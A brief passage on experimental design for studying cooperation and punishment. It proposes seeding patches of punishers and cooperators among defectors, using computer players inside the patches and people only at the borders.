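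The test could be much shorter if researchers began with separate patches of punishers and cooperators among defectors, as in some of the simulations, and watched the borders for a few dozen rounds. Computer-controlled players could fill the insides of the patches, so that people would be needed only along the borders. Researchers would need a separate experiment with a random start to test whether such patches form among people.
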